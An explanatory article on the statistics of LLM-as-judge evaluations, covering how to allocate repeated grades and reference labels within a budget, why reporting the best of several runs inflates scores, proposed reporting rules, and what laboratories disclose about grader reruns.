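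Repeats are more useful when the decision concerns one particular answer, since new questions can't help there. Dividing repeats equally among answers wastes calls on clear cases. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) instead adjusts the number of runs for each answer as grading proceeds, to make the largest error as small as possible. A developer who knew the variance of each answer's scores would assign runs in proportion to it.

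Suppose one answer's scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, and nine other answers' scores each have a standard deviation of 0.2. Grading every answer ten times takes 100 calls and leaves the noisy answer with a standard error of 0.32. Grading the noisy answer 73 times and the others three times each also takes 100 calls, but reduces the largest standard error to 0.12.

In practice, a developer has to estimate the variances while spending the budget. *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026) extends the approach to several graders with different costs and variances. But choosing graders for their low variance could favour one that is consistently wrong.

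Correct labels may be worth more than any of these calls. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) derives a rule for dividing a budget between grades from a cheap grader and expensive reference labels, which correct the grader's errors. For one system:

labels ÷ graded answers = √[(cost of a grade × calibration variance) ÷ (cost of a label × sampling variance)]

Calibration variance is the uncertainty from having few labels, and sampling variance is the uncertainty from having few graded answers. If the two are equal and a label costs 100 times as much as a grade, the developer should buy one label for every ten graded answers. By this rule, *Causal Judge Evaluation* should have labelled about 17% of the answers in its experiment, but it labelled only 5%.

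A developer comparing several systems can reuse the same labels for all of them, so the best ratio rises with the number of systems. This works only if the grader makes similar errors on every system. If the grader scores one system's style more favorably, that system would need a separate correction.

### Why the best of several runs is too high

If a developer evaluates a model several times and reports the highest score, that score will usually be too high. Luck differs between runs, and picking the highest score tends to pick the luckiest run. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, the expected excess is:

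expected excess = average maximum of *K* standard normal draws × standard deviation between evaluations

The highest of *K* evaluations is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean when *K* is two, 1.16 when it is five and 1.54 when it is ten. With Gemini's run-to-run standard deviation of 0.70 points on Arena-Hard, the best of ten identical runs would be about 1.1 points too high on average.

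Developers who can also change the prompt or the grader can exploit more variation. In Messing's simulation, the highest score among ten configurations was 0.26 points too high on a scale from 1 to 5. Averaging over eight prompts reduced that excess by only 12%, because most of the variation came from the choice of grader. Averaging over three graders reduced it by 30%, and averaging over three graders and five prompts reduced it by 46%. Developers can't choose the grader on a leaderboard that fixes it, but they can still try several versions of their model.

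Singh and colleagues, whom Messing cites, found that Meta tested 27 private versions of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers, and published only the best. By the formula, choosing among 27 equally good versions inflates the winner's score by about 30% more than choosing among ten. Messing's figure of 40% is too high. Some of the 27 versions were probably better than others, so part of the winner's lead may have been real.

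Developers can make the same mistake innocently by trying ten prompts and reporting the score of the best one. They can avoid it by evaluating that prompt again, preferably on new questions, and reporting only the new score.

### Rules for reporting

Four of these authors propose rules for evaluations that use LLM graders:

| Author | Repeats | Graders | Interpreting the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
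| Ayyagari | At least five runs, with every run's scores published | At least two, from different model families | Call neighbouring models tied unless a test on the same questions separates them |
| Anand | State whether the evaluation ran more than once and whether the service cached replies | State which graders would have been acceptable | Give the minimum detectable difference beside any improvement |
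| Messing | State the number of runs and the temperature | State the model, version, provider and date | For subjective tasks, publish the variance components |
| Sunkavalli | Use repeats for stability, not accuracy | Fix the version and regularly re-score the same answers | Correct the scores against human marks |

Ayyagari recommends at least five runs, while one run is always best in Anand's calculations. The two recommendations serve different purposes, since repeated runs show readers how noisy the grader is, but adding questions and graders does more to reduce the error in a comparison.

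Five runs also give little information about any single item. If a model loses all five, its chance of winning another could still be as high as about 45%. Two runs of a large benchmark are enough to estimate its overall flip rate, so evaluators can spend the rest of the budget on questions and graders.

*LLJ Cards*, by Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), offers another framework for designing and reporting evaluations with LLM graders. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), sets out a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, developed with advice from 23 experts. It asks developers to report the number of evaluation runs, a measure of uncertainty, which grader they used, and whether they compared it with people or other graders. The standard covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer could meet it by clearly describing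 a poor evaluation.

### What laboratories disclose

There seems to be no public count of how often AI laboratories rerun their graders on the same answers. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three laboratory reports from spring 2025 against the STREAM reporting standard. All three were weak on detailed test conditions and examples of test material, but the comparison gives no figure for grader reruns.

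Public benchmark results often omit basic settings. *Evaluation Cards*, a 2026 project, collected more than 100,000 results for 5,816 models. According to the project's website, EvalEval's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, 78% of results omit at least one relevant detail of the set-up, and 76% omit the decoding settings, such as temperature. These figures cover all kinds of benchmarks, including many that don't use an LLM grader.

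Digital Applied (2026) reports that the coding scores in Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 are averages over five trials unless otherwise noted. These trials are repeated attempts by the tested model, not repeated grades of the same answer.
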